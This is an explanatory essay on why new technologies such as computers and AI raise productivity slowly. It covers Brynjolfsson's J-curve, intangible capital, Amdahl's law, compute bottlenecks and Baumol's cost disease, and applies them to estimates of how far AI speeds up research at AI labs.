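| 5 years | 0.024 | 0.018 | 1,606 |
| 7 years | 0.028 | 0.022 | 488 |

An earlier version of *Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2003) found that computers roughly paid for themselves over one year, and that their estimated effect was more than twice as large over five to seven years. The published version covers 527 firms and puts the long-run contribution at up to five times the short-run one. Brynjolfsson and Hitt concluded that the extra gain came from changes firms made alongside the computers, such as retraining staff and redesigning work, which take years and mostly do not appear in a firm's accounts as investment.

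The delay is less certain than the headline ratio. The estimates fall almost to zero at three years before they rise, and the margin of error around the seven-year estimate runs from about zero to almost 0.06. Errors in counting computers could also produce a rising pattern, because they distort small one-year changes more than large seven-year ones. Brynjolfsson and Hitt tried to correct for this by predicting each firm's computer purchases from outside conditions, such as energy prices, and from the kind of equipment it already had. The corrected elasticities were 0.020 over one year, 0.034 over three, 0.019 over five and 0.036 over seven. These are mostly higher than the original estimates, which strengthens the case that computers were productive, but they don't rise steadily.

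It is also possible that good firms simply buy more computers. Brynjolfsson and Hitt's review cites a study which found that factories with the most advanced technology were often already more productive than others before they installed it. They also found that about half of the apparent benefit of computers disappears when they compare each firm only with itself over time, but the other half remains, so differences between firms are not the whole explanation. Good firms also spend more on research and development, but that spending did not show the same rise over longer periods.

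### Decentralised decisions

If reorganisation explains the long-run gain, firms that reorganised should have gained more than firms that only bought machines. Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Timothy Bresnahan tested this with a survey of about 400 large firms. Those with more computers tended to give more authority to individuals and teams, employ better-educated workers and screen applicants more carefully. In firms more decentralised than the median, the elasticity of output with respect to information technology was 13 percent higher. Firms in the top half for both computers and decentralisation were 5 percent more productive than firms in the top half for only one of them.

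This comparison matters because a manager who likes new ideas might adopt both computers and teams even if neither helped the other. In that case the combination would bring no extra productivity. Firms could even be worse off if they bought computers without adopting new ways of working, according to AcaWiki's *Beyond the productivity paradox*, a summary of an article that the pair wrote in 1998.

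A manufacturer of medical products, which the researchers call MacroMed, shows how this could happen. It bought computer-controlled equipment to make a greater variety of products, stopped paying workers by the piece and let them schedule the machines. The results fell well short of managers' expectations. One well-meaning worker explained that the key to productivity was to avoid stopping the machine to change products. That had been true of the old machines, and the new equipment was flexible enough for workers to run it in much the same way. But the new equipment was meant to switch products quickly, and long runs filled the factory with half-finished goods.

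Management finally moved the equipment to a new site with young employees who knew little about the old methods. Productivity rose so much that managers had the windows painted black to keep competitors from looking in. Owners of old mills had also often needed new buildings to benefit from electric motors, but at MacroMed the main obstacle was habit. A competitor that bought the same machines would still have to work out how to use them.

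### Making computers and using them

Growth accounting can divide the revival into the part that came from using computers and the part that came from making them. Buying computers adds to capital deepening, while better methods in computer and chip factories raise total factor productivity in those industries and therefore in the whole economy.

The second part is difficult to measure directly, so Oliner and Sichel inferred it from prices. If chips become much cheaper every year and the industry's own costs are steady, its factories must be getting more out of the same inputs, or they would go out of business. By this method, total factor productivity grew 45 percent a year in chip-making from 1996 to 1999, 16.3 percent in computer-making and 0.63 percent in the rest of business. Weighting each by its size gives the total:

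0.009 × 45 + 0.013 × 16.3 + 0.987 × 0.63 = 1.24 percent a year

The weights add up to slightly more than one because chips are used to make other products. Computers and the chips inside them made up less than 2 percent of output, yet they accounted for nearly two-fifths of the growth in total factor productivity.

In these data, which include a major revision made in October 1999, output per hour grew 1.61 percent a year from 1991 to 1995 and 2.66 percent a year from 1996 to 1999. Oliner and Sichel divide the increase in growth as follows.

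| Source of faster growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Using computers, software and communication equipment | 0.46 |
| Making computers and the chips in them | 0.26 |
| Making other chips | 0.11 |
| Total factor productivity in all other industries | 0.32 |
| Other capital | 0.04 |
| Skills of the workforce | −0.13 |
| Total (after rounding) | 1.05 |

The first two rows account for about two-thirds of the revival. The small-share argument had implied that computers would matter more once firms owned more of them, and they did. But hardware's share of income rose only from 1.4 to 1.8 percent, which by itself would have raised its contribution from about 0.25 to 0.32 points a year. The contribution reached 0.62, mostly because the stock of hardware was growing 36 percent a year instead of 17.5. The use of computers therefore raised growth mainly through an investment boom that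 was too large to last indefinitely.

The internet contributed little to the recovery in productivity growth at first. Oliner and Sichel took a generous estimate of online sales in 1999, $135 billion, and assumed that selling online used 10 percent fewer resources than selling offline. The saving came to about $15 billion in an economy producing $7 trillion, which added less than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth.

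Other economists got different results from similar data. Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh estimated that computer hardware added 0.36 points a year to output growth from 1996 to 1998, about double its earlier contribution but well below the 0.58 that Oliner and Sichel found for the same years. Jorgenson and Stiroh counted the services of houses and consumer goods as output, which makes business computers a smaller share of the total, and they assumed that a new computer becomes productive only after a year. Michael Kiley assumed that installing computers disrupts a firm's other work. In his model, the disruption reduced output by more than the computers added, so hardware subtracted 0.27 points a year from growth between 1985 and 1998. Oliner and Sichel thought his model exaggerated start-up costs, since computer systems need training and support long after a firm installs them.

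Robert Gordon doubted that computer users had gained anything. In 1999 he estimated that, excluding the effect of the economic boom, growth in output per hour had risen by 0.3 percentage points. He attributed all of this increase to better methods in computer manufacturing, which left none for the rest of the economy. Revised data later raised his estimate of the underlying increase to 0.5 points, leaving 0.2 for other causes. Economists therefore disagreed mostly about how much of the revival was a temporary effect of strong demand, and they could not settle the question while the boom continued.

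Computer users could have had some success even if their measured productivity stayed flat. Brynjolfsson and Hitt imagine an insurance company that spends the same amount on computers every year while the price of computers halves over two years. The national accounts then record twice as much computer input. The company has to find a productive use for all of it just to keep its measured productivity from falling.

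### Growth slowed again

Productivity growth fell by more than half after 2004, although several economists had expected the gains to last. Oliner and Sichel suspected in 2000 that a sizable part would continue for some years. Fernald and Ramnath (2003), at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, explained why information technology might keep raising productivity "for years to come".

Computers and phones were still improving quickly, so the mismeasurement explanation returned. *Does the United States have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem* (Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf, 2016) found that official statistics understated improvements in hardware, and that the error had grown for some types. But the statistics had also understated them before 2004, when the United States made more of its own hardware. National output includes only what a country produces, so an error in the price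 of imported computers has little effect on it.

Suppose the statistics understate the annual improvement in computers by 10 percentage points when computer-making is 2 percent of output. Measured growth in total output is then 0.2 points too low. If they later understate the improvement by 15 points but computer-making has shrunk to 1 percent of output, the error is only 0.15 points. Correcting both periods would raise growth more in the earlier one and make the slowdown larger. Byrne and colleagues found this pattern in the actual data for labour productivity, with a weaker effect on total factor productivity.

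Syverson tested whether the missing output consists of free or very cheap digital services. He calculated that if growth had not slowed after 2004, American output would have been about $3 trillion higher by 2015, or $9,200 per person. The largest published estimate of what digital services were worth to consumers was less than a third of that. If these services explained the gap, countries that use them more should have had larger measured slowdowns, but he found no such relationship. The technology industries would also have to have grown far faster than the statistics show, and wages should have risen relative to measured output, because companies were paying people to make things that they then gave away. He found little evidence of either.

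### A higher level or faster growth

The earlier gains remained after growth slowed. A firm that reorganises its warehouses around computers becomes more productive during the change and stays more productive afterwards, but it cannot make the same change twice. Ten years of growth at 2.8 percent instead of 1.6 percent leaves output per hour about 12 percent higher. In 2015, after the weak years, American output per hour was still about 9 percent higher than if it had grown steadily at 1.6 percent from 1995. A similar gain in an AI lab would make models improve faster for a while, then at the old rate from a higher starting point.

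Gordon argues that computers contributed to growth only briefly. Byrne and colleagues also regard 1995 to 2004 as an anomaly, when the internet and the reorganisation of distribution caused a one-time rise in the level of productivity. Equitable Growth's *Must-read*, a short comment on their paper, disputes how much of the surge technology explains. Those years were also the only period in the past four decades with sustained high demand, which the comment suggests could account for 30 to 50 percent of the rise in growth. If so, computers contributed less to the revival than its timing suggests.

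### The factories that used computers

Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2014), in *Return of the Solow Paradox?*, looked for the gain in American manufacturing between 1980 and 2009. They ranked 387 industries by the share of investment spent on computers. Output per worker grew by about an extra 10 percent a decade in industries one standard deviation more computer-intensive, but nearly all of the difference came from industries that made computers. Among the other 359, the more computer-intensive industries had an advantage of at most a few percent in the late 1990s, which shrank after 2001 and was gone by 2009.

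Computer spending might be a poor measure of how much technology a factory uses, so the researchers also used a survey of 17 advanced technologies, including robots and computer-controlled machine tools. In the industries that used these technologies most, output per worker rose relatively fast in the 1980s and 1990s, but the advantage stopped growing after 1999.

From the 1990s onwards, output in computer-intensive industries fell relative to other industries, and output per worker rose only because employment fell even faster. This was also odd, because an industry whose costs are cut by computers should be able to lower its prices and sell more. Unrecorded improvements in quality could make output look too low after adjusting for prices, but the dollar value of sales, which needs no such adjustment, fell too.

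This is strong evidence against a large, lasting gain for manufacturers that bought computers, but weaker evidence about the economy as a whole. The method compares industries, so it cannot detect a gain that all of them shared, and it leaves out shops, banks and warehouses. Acemoglu and colleagues accept both points, although they note that earlier work by Stiroh found the gains of the 1990s in manufacturing too. Their regressions also include no measure of foreign competition, which could have reduced output in some industries independently of computers.

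One of their checks fits the idea of a delay. When they compared computer spending from different years, spending in 1977 and 1982 best predicted productivity growth in the 1990s, and the most recent figures, from 2002 and 2007, were the worst predictors. Industries that bought computers early may have needed ten or more years to benefit from them, but they may also have differed from other industries in some other way. None of the spending measures predicted faster productivity growth in the 2000s.

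## Why can productivity fall before it rises?

Productivity can fall after a firm adopts a new technology because some of its staff stop making goods and start preparing to use it. The firm's accounts show the drop in output, but usually not the new methods and skills the firm gains. Economists call the lasting value of such preparation intangible capital. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains that when this capital goes unmeasured, measured productivity first dips below its true level and later rises above it, which looks like a J on a graph. The dip can also be real, because changing how people work often disrupts production for a while.

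### A firm that redesigns its work

Suppose a firm has 100 workers, who each make 100 units a year. In years 2 and 3 it moves ten of them from production to redesigning the process. In year 4 they return, and with the new process every worker makes 105 units.

| Year | Workers in production | Units made | Units per worker employed | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | |
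| 2 | 90 | 9,000 | 90 | −10% |
| 3 | 90 | 9,000 | 90 | 0% |
| 4 | 100 | 10,500 | 105 | +16.7% |
| 5 | 100 | 10,500 | 105 | 0% |

The firm's workers did their jobs as well in year 2 as before. If the redesign is worth what it cost, the firm produced 9,000 units of goods and another 1,000 units' worth of redesign, the same total as before. Accounts that included the redesign as output and capital would therefore show no fall in year 2 and no jump in total factor productivity in year 4. By year 4 the firm owns a redesign that cost 2,000 units, and the extra 500 units a year are the return on it, just as a new machine's extra output is the return on the machine. Ordinary accounts leave out the redesign both as output and as capital, so measured productivity growth is too low while the firm builds it and too high when the firm begins to use it.

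The dip and rebound don't show whether the redesign was a good idea. Output per worker rises by 15 units in year 4, but 10 of those come from workers returning to production, so measured productivity would have grown 11 percent that year even if the redesign had achieved nothing. The firm needs four years of extra output to make up for the 2,000 units it gave up, so it loses money if the new process goes out of date after three.

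### The formula for the gap

Firms often build intangible capital alongside something that accountants do record. A company that buys software, for example, also trains people to use it. In an earlier version of the same paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) use this link to work out the error in measured growth. For one type of recorded investment, the gap is:

true g(A) − measured g(A) = (m − 1) × s × (g(I) − g(K))

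As before, g(A) is the growth of total factor productivity. The multiplier m is the value to the firm of one dollar of recorded investment, including the intangible capital that comes with it. Recorded investment makes up a share s of output and grows at g(I), while the capital stock it builds grows at g(K). With several types of investment, the total gap is the sum of the gaps for each type.

Suppose firms spend 2 percent of output on software, and each dollar comes with nine dollars' worth of training and reorganisation, so m is 10. If software investment grows 10 percent a year and the stock of software grows 7 percent, measured productivity growth is too low by 9 × 0.02 × 3 = 0.54 percentage points. If investment growth later slows to 3 percent while the stock grows 6 percent, measured growth is too high by the same amount.

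Investment tends to grow faster than the stock at first because the stock contains many years of purchases. Suppose a firm has $100 million of software that loses 15 percent of its value each year. If the firm raises its annual spending from $20 million to $30 million, investment grows 50 percent, but the stock grows only 15 percent. If it spends $30 million again the next year, investment does not grow, but the stock still grows 11 percent. The error therefore changes direction as soon as spending levels off.

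In the long run, intangible investment and the stock of intangible capital grow at the same rate, and the error in measured productivity growth disappears. Even large intangible investment therefore does not distort measured growth if it is steady. In the toy case, a firm that always kept ten people on redesign would have a lower level of measured productivity but no dip.

### Inferring intangible capital from share prices

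The multiplier is hard to observe because accountants do not record most intangible capital. Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from stock market values. If a company's recorded assets are worth $10 million and investors value the company at $15 million, they presumably think it owns something else worth $5 million. The 2018 version compares market values with recorded assets for American public companies from 1961 to 2017, using about 665,000 observations. Each dollar of ordinary assets was associated with about one dollar of market value, while each dollar of accumulated research spending was associated with $1.85 to $2.98, depending on what else the analysis accounted for.

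Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not have similar company data for software and hardware, so they used a multiplier of 10. They rounded this down from the result of a 2002 study by Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang, in which each dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of market value.

This inference depends on investors pricing companies correctly. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the value of research capital separately for each year, it varied substantially with overall share prices. A stock market bubble would therefore look like a burst of investment in training and reorganisation. A company with few competitors can also be worth more than its assets because investors expect high profits. And as the firm-level studies of computers found, well-run firms may buy more computers, so the method may count the value of good management as something that came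 with the computers.

The multiplier for computers is also imprecise. Its standard error is about $4, so anything from roughly 4 to 20 is plausible. The correction to growth is proportional to m − 1, so it could be anywhere from a third to twice as large as it would be with a multiplier of 10. The calculation also uses the same multiplier for every year, although a dollar of software may have needed more or less reorganisation in 1995 than in 2015.

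### Research, software and hardware

The 2018 version has separate estimates for three types of investment around the end of 2016.

| Type of investment | Error in the level of total factor productivity | Error in its annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Almost none | Almost none |
| Software | True level 18.2% higher | 0.86 points too low |
| Computer hardware | True level 4.4% higher | About 0.2 points too high |

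Research spending comes with a lot of intangible capital, but companies have invested in it steadily for decades, so the errors in measured productivity growth cancel. Software investment was still growing fast. Hardware investment had slowed after the internet boom of the late 1990s, so measured productivity growth was already too high, though measured productivity was still below its true level.

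For all three types together, the 2018 version put true total factor productivity 22 percent above the measured level at the end of 2017. The published 2021 version put it 15.9 percent above the official level on the same date, counting the intangible capital that comes with hardware and software. Syverson (2022), in slides also titled *The Productivity J-Curve*, gave 12.4 percent for software alone in 2016, down from 18.2 percent. The official statistics probably miss a great deal of intangible capital, but the exact percentage is very uncertain.

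Intangible capital also does not explain why productivity growth slowed after 2004. Measured total factor productivity growth fell from 1.63 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40 percent in 2005–2017, a drop of 1.23 points. Correcting for intangible capital raises the two figures to 2.53 and 0.85 percent, which increases the drop to 1.68 points. Correcting the prices of computers also made the slowdown larger.

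Brynjolfsson and colleagues also asked whether AI could already have caused a dip by 2017. American output had grown 0.55 percentage points a year more slowly since 2010 than in 2000–2007, which amounted to $107 billion in the 2017 economy. Companies had invested $26 billion to $39 billion in AI in 2016. To account for the missing output, they would have had to make another $2.70 to $4.10 of unrecorded investment for each of those dollars. Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered this plausible for 2017. But AI investment had been several times smaller a few years before, so it could hardly have caused much of the earlier slowdown.

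### Waiting for compatible inputs

The firm in the toy case could carry out the whole redesign itself, but firms often need things that only others can supply. Factory owners who wanted a motor on every machine, for instance, had to wait for suitable machine tools.

*A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (Helpman and Trajtenberg, 1994) models economic growth driven by general-purpose technologies. Each new generation of such a technology prompts investment in inputs that work with it, and the technology affects the economy only once enough of them are available. Growth therefore comes in two-phase cycles. In the first phase, resources go into developing the inputs, and output and productivity grow slowly or even decline. Growth picks up only in the second phase.

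Suppose a new technology needs ten compatible inputs before it outperforms the old one, and 5 percent of the workforce leaves production to develop two of them a year. Output is then about 5 percent lower for five years. It doesn't recover until all ten inputs are ready, because the first nine bring no immediate benefit. If a new generation of the technology came every four years and needed entirely different inputs, the benefit would never arrive.

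In a second paper, *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, Helpman and Trajtenberg model industries that adopt the technology one after another. Each adoption starts its own two-phase cycle, so an economy could slow down several times before sustained growth begins at the end of the series. They suggested that the history of electrification, and perhaps of computers, might support the original model. But slow growth followed by fast growth also fits other explanations, including the changes in wages and immigration that helped American factories in the 1920s.

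### AI in American factories

Data on individual factories are a better test because they can show whether the adopters themselves went through a dip. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, worked with the US Census Bureau to collect such data. They used a mandatory 2021 survey of manufacturing plants and a separate panel of about 55,000 manufacturing firms observed in 2012 and 2017. They then tracked the surviving firms' growth until 2021.

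*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 22.8 percent of about 28,500 plants surveyed reported any use of AI in 2021. Most of the plants that used AI did so for only a small part of their work. The survey predates ChatGPT and similar tools, and it asked about systems that learn from their surroundings, such as machine vision for checking quality.

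Before any adjustments, plants that used more AI appeared to produce more. The advantage disappeared when the researchers controlled for size and industry, and it became a loss when they also controlled for management practices, age and the amount of machinery. They used three methods to estimate the loss for a plant or firm whose AI use was one standard deviation higher.

| Comparison | Estimated loss of productivity |
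|---|---|
| Different plants in 2021 | 1.33% |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | About 2% |
| Plants whose use of AI depended on having AI skills on site | About 44% |

The 44 percent figure applies only to marginal adopters, which made up about 3 percent of the plants. To estimate it, the researchers compared plants whose managers listed a lack of AI expertise as a barrier with plants whose managers did not. The comparison is valid only if expertise affects productivity solely through AI use. One check supports this assumption. In workshops that make small custom orders, where expertise did not lead to more AI use, it had no clear link to productivity either. But managers who saw no lack of expertise used only about 8 percent more AI. The method attributes the whole difference in productivity to that small difference in use, so it would greatly magnify the effect of any other difference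 between the plants. The estimates of 1 to 2 percent are a better guide to the typical adopter, although errors in measuring AI use could make them too small.

McElheran and colleagues attribute the loss to real disruption as well as mismeasurement. Plants that adopted AI accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut staff. Unrecorded intangible investment would lower measured productivity, but it would not by itself increase the stock of half-finished goods. However, these results come from the same comparison as the 44 percent figure, so they share its weakness. The April 2025 version of the paper described its evidence as causal, but the December version says the comparison was not meant to give definitive causal estimates.

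The researchers cannot date the recovery because they do not know the year each firm adopted AI and their performance data end in 2022. Firms that used AI by 2017 and survived to 2021 had faster growth in sales, employment and output per worker over those four years. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2 percent more growth in output per worker. This gain is about as large as the earlier 2 percent loss, but the loss is an average for firms of all ages, so the typical adopter may not have recovered by 2021. The growth figures also exclude firms that closed, so they overstate the benefits of adoption if AI contributed to any closures.

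Plants at least 25 years old accounted for most or all of the loss, while the youngest firms seem to have had no dip. Firms that aimed to grow by entering new markets or launching products also lost less, but firms that competed on low prices did not. Old plants that adopted AI often dropped established management practices, and fewer of their front-line workers reviewed performance figures or knew the production targets. The researchers estimate that dropping these practices explains about half of the loss at old plants. These plants seem to have given up useful habits, unlike MacroMed, the medical manufacturer, where workers kept habits that no longer suited the machines.

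The productivity loss at one plant may also overstate the loss to the company that owns it. In companies with several plants, those without AI were more productive if other plants in the company used it. McElheran and colleagues estimate this gain at 40 percent, again using a method that produces very large numbers.

### The same dip in an AI lab

An AI lab could go through a similar dip. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers and its capability index rises 5 points every half-year. In the second half-year, 20 of them switch from improving models to building automatic tests, tools and workflows that let AI agents run experiments without constant supervision. When they return to improving models, everyone gets 20 percent more done. For simplicity, assume that progress is proportional to the amount of research.

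| Half-year | Researchers improving models | Index points gained | Total compared with the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 80 | 4 | −1 |
| 3 | 100 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 100 | 6 | +1 |

The lab breaks even after a year and is ahead after that. Progress in the third half-year is 50 percent faster than in the second, but only 20 percent faster than before the reorganisation. Anyone measuring acceleration should therefore use a period before the dip as the baseline. The dip might not be visible, because one point is a small change and the index moves only when the lab has a new model to test.

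Staff time would be easier to check. A lab that blames slow progress on reorganisation should be able to show how many researchers it moved to building tools and when they are due to return. If it moved only a few, the J-curve is a poor explanation for the slow progress.

The lab may also have to keep rebuilding its tools. New models arrive every few months, and a workflow designed around the weaknesses of one model may be useless for the next. If 20 researchers have to work on tools permanently, the other 80 produce 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 points a year, slightly less than the 10 points the lab managed before it had agents. The tools would have to make each of those 80 researchers 25 percent more productive for the lab to match its earlier output. Agents could take over some of the rebuilding, but that would use computing power.

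These figures also assume that 20 percent more research makes models improve 20 percent faster. If the lab lacks the computing power to test the extra ideas, the gain will be smaller no matter how well the lab reorganises, and the lab may never recover the point it lost.

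## Why might faster tasks fail to speed up the whole?

Faster tasks can fail to speed up the whole because the rest of the work still takes as long as before. If coding is half of a researcher's job, even instant coding may only double the researcher's speed. Discoveries also tend to get harder as a field advances, so the effect of a one-time increase in research wears off. Unlike the delays in factories, these limits do not go away with time. They matter less if researchers can replace slow work with fast work, or if AI tools take over the slow work too.

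### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can run in parallel. The same arithmetic applies to any job that consists of several tasks. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and 20 hours reading, planning and interpreting results. If coding becomes ten times faster, the same work takes 2 + 20 = 22 hours, so the researcher is 40/22, or about 1.8, times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the other 20 hours would remain, so faster coding can at most double the researcher's speed.

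The overall gain depends on the task's share of the work as well as on how much faster the task becomes. If coding took 90 percent of a researcher's week, a tenfold improvement in coding speed would make the researcher 5.3 times as fast overall.

### Replacing slow work with fast work

Amdahl's law assumes that every result needs the same mix of tasks. But when code becomes faster to write, a researcher might run an experiment instead of spending a day working out the answer on paper. In economics, the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Inputs with σ = 0 are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, while inputs with σ above 1 are substitutes, like butter and margarine.

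A production function with constant elasticity of substitution keeps σ the same however much of each input there is. Kwa uses one to work out the overall speed-up for researchers who divide their time as productively as possible:

[p × s^(σ−1) + (1 − p)]^(1/(σ−1))

At σ = 0 this is Amdahl's law, and as σ approaches 1 it becomes s^p. The table shows the overall speed-up when coding starts as half the work.

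| σ | Coding 10 times faster | Coding instant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 1 | 3.2 | No limit |
| 2 | 5.5 | No limit |

The overall speedup always has a ceiling when σ, the elasticity of substitution between coding and other research work, is below 1. As coding gets faster, researchers at σ = 0.5 spend less time on it, about 24 percent of the week. At σ = 2 they spend more, 91 percent, because code can replace most of what they used to do.

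### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa applied this formula to the eightfold rise in code per contributor that Anthropic reported. The amount of code depends on both how fast people code and how long they spend coding, so the eightfold figure limits which combinations of the two are possible. Kwa assumes that coding took half of researchers' time before AI and that nothing else has sped up.

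| σ | Implied speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

When researchers produce eight times as much code, the overall speed-up hardly depends on σ, which measures how easily code substitutes for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers must have cut their coding time, so only an enormous coding speed-up could explain the increase in code. That speed-up frees nearly half the week for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend most of the week on it, and a smaller coding speed-up is enough to explain the increase. These two effects nearly cancel here, but they would not cancel as closely at other levels of output.

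Kwa considers values of σ below 0.5 implausible, because they would require researchers to code more than 23 times as fast while spending less than 17 percent of their time coding. Fixed proportions are impossible in this model, because total code could at most double if every line needed as much other work as before.

A reader commenting on the note pointed out that a sceptic could reverse this argument. If other work is a bottleneck, eight times as much code means researchers are writing code that does little for research. Kwa's formula rules this out by assuming that researchers divide their time sensibly. Another objection was that much of the new code probably goes into products such as Claude Code, which earn money without advancing research. Code is also easy to count, which gives staff a reason to produce more of it.

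METR's *AI usage survey* (2026) separates speed from value for a similar reason. People use AI to quickly do extra tasks that were not worth doing before, which inflates measures of speed. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing a whole statistical method for a single check.

AI-written code may also be longer. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers who were allowed to use AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code per task. Dividing the eightfold increase in output by a middle value of 1.83 reduces it to 4.4. If AI also speeds up routine code more than important code, the overall speed-up is only 1.84 to 2.08. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, and output still rose to 8 times that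 level in mid-2026. A colleague at METR, who was more sceptical, suggested that the real increase might be about 2.5 times, which would make researchers only 1.6 times as fast at σ = 1.

The result also depends on the assumption that coding took half of researchers' time. At σ = 1 the overall speed-up is 8^p, where p is the share of their time spent coding. That gives 1.9 if the share was 30 percent and 4.3 if it was 70 percent. Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5 is reasonable, but only Anthropic could measure the actual share.

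### Computing power

Limited computing power for experiments can hold back research even when researchers work faster. Kwa cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who suggested that a lab's rate of research is proportional to (speed of researchers)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45. By this formula, if researchers become 2.83 times as fast and computing power stays the same, research speeds up by a factor of 2.83^0.55 = 1.77. Researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as fast to double the rate of research.

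*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an exponent of 0.7 for cognitive labour, which would give 2.07. The exponent comes from labour's share of all research spending. AI labs spend an unusually large share on chips, so 0.7 is probably too high for them.

Greenblatt's formula assumes σ = 1. The next table uses the same weights with other values of σ, and shows how much research speeds up when computing power is fixed and research labour rises 2.83-fold or 100-fold.

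| σ | Research labour × 2.83 | Research labour × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 12.6 |
| 2.58 | 1.9 | 41 |

The value of σ has little effect on the gain from a 2.83-fold increase unless σ is close to zero, but it would greatly affect the gain if agents eventually did the work of a hundred times as many researchers.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the two are good substitutes, labs should have responded by buying much more computing power per employee. They did, and the resulting estimate of σ is 2.58.

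But the labs' models also grew, so a useful experiment needed more computing power. Experiments near the size of the largest models became more expensive relative to wages. When Whitfill and Wu count these experiments instead of raw computing power, their estimate of σ falls to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, more research labour would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

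These estimates use only 27 observations and depend on a weak assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they set it at one third of training computing power for every lab and year. This fixes the number of large experiments each lab could run, which is what the second estimate is about. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. The data are therefore not enough to distinguish a mild bottleneck from a complete one.

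### Review and the choice of problems

Agents can also create work for people. *Writing vs shipping code* models software production as a series of layers. Tools such as autocomplete help people write code faster, but when an agent writes a complete set of changes, a person still has to review them. Suppose the researcher spent 4 of the 20 hours of other work reviewing code, and AI-written code takes twice as long to review. The week's work then takes 2 + 8 + 16 = 26 hours instead of 22, and the overall speed-up falls from 1.8 to 1.5.

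The order of tasks also affects the gain, according to *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026). If an agent can do three steps in a row, a person needs to check only the final result. If the same three steps alternate with human ones, the person has to check the agent's work and take over three times.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies human verification as the bottleneck that would remain even if AI did 99 percent of the work. By Amdahl's law, however, the remaining 1 percent would still allow the whole process to become up to 100 times faster.

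The choice of problems may also limit the speedup. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Running more experiments can make up for poorer choices, but it takes more computing power. Suppose experienced researchers pick ideas that work one time in five, and an agent's ideas work one time in 25. On average, the researchers need 10 experiments for two successes and the agent needs 50. If chips are the bottleneck, generating ideas faster does little to make up for the agent's lower success rate.

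These shares can all change. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research tasks as complements, but more capable AI shrinks the share that only people can do. If that share fell from a half to a tenth, the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law would rise from 2 times to 10 times. Whether the gain stays small therefore depends much more on how quickly agents take over new kinds of work than on how fast they become at coding.

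### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol observed that a string quartet needs as many musicians and as much time as it ever did, while factories need less and less labour. The quartet therefore becomes more expensive relative to factory goods. If people still want both, spending shifts towards the activities that improve slowly, and these increasingly determine how fast the whole economy grows.

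The same thing happens in the researcher's week. After coding becomes ten times faster, it takes only 2 of 22 hours, or 9 percent. If it becomes ten times faster again, the week's work falls from 22 hours to 20.2, a gain of 9 percent, compared with 82 percent from the first tenfold improvement.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in 2017. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), they found that AI could in principle replace people in producing ideas and make growth explode, but that tasks that are hard to improve would hold growth back. Benjamin Jones later made the same argument about the steps within research. Computers are a precedent for this. Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), says a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines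 of the early 1970s. American growth nevertheless stayed at about 2 percent a year.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate how much an economy gains if machines become infinitely productive at some of its tasks. If those tasks account for a share x of national output, output rises by a factor of:

(1 / (1 − x))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2 percent of American output, so if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2 percent. Automating half of all paid labour, which accounts for a third of output, would raise output by only 18 percent at the paper's preferred σ of 0.3.

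These figures are small partly because the calculation leaves the replaced workers and machines idle. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and were equally productive there, the second gain would be almost 80 percent instead of 18 percent. Researchers in an AI lab can usually move from coding to other work within days, so the 18 percent figure is a poor guide there.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that 87 percent of the growth in American total factor productivity since 1950 would not have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks. This estimate is fragile because they asked ChatGPT which tasks each industry had automated and when. In their main result, machines' productivity grew 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's, but the gap shrinks to 0.1 points if the true rate of automation was half the rate implied by ChatGPT's answers.

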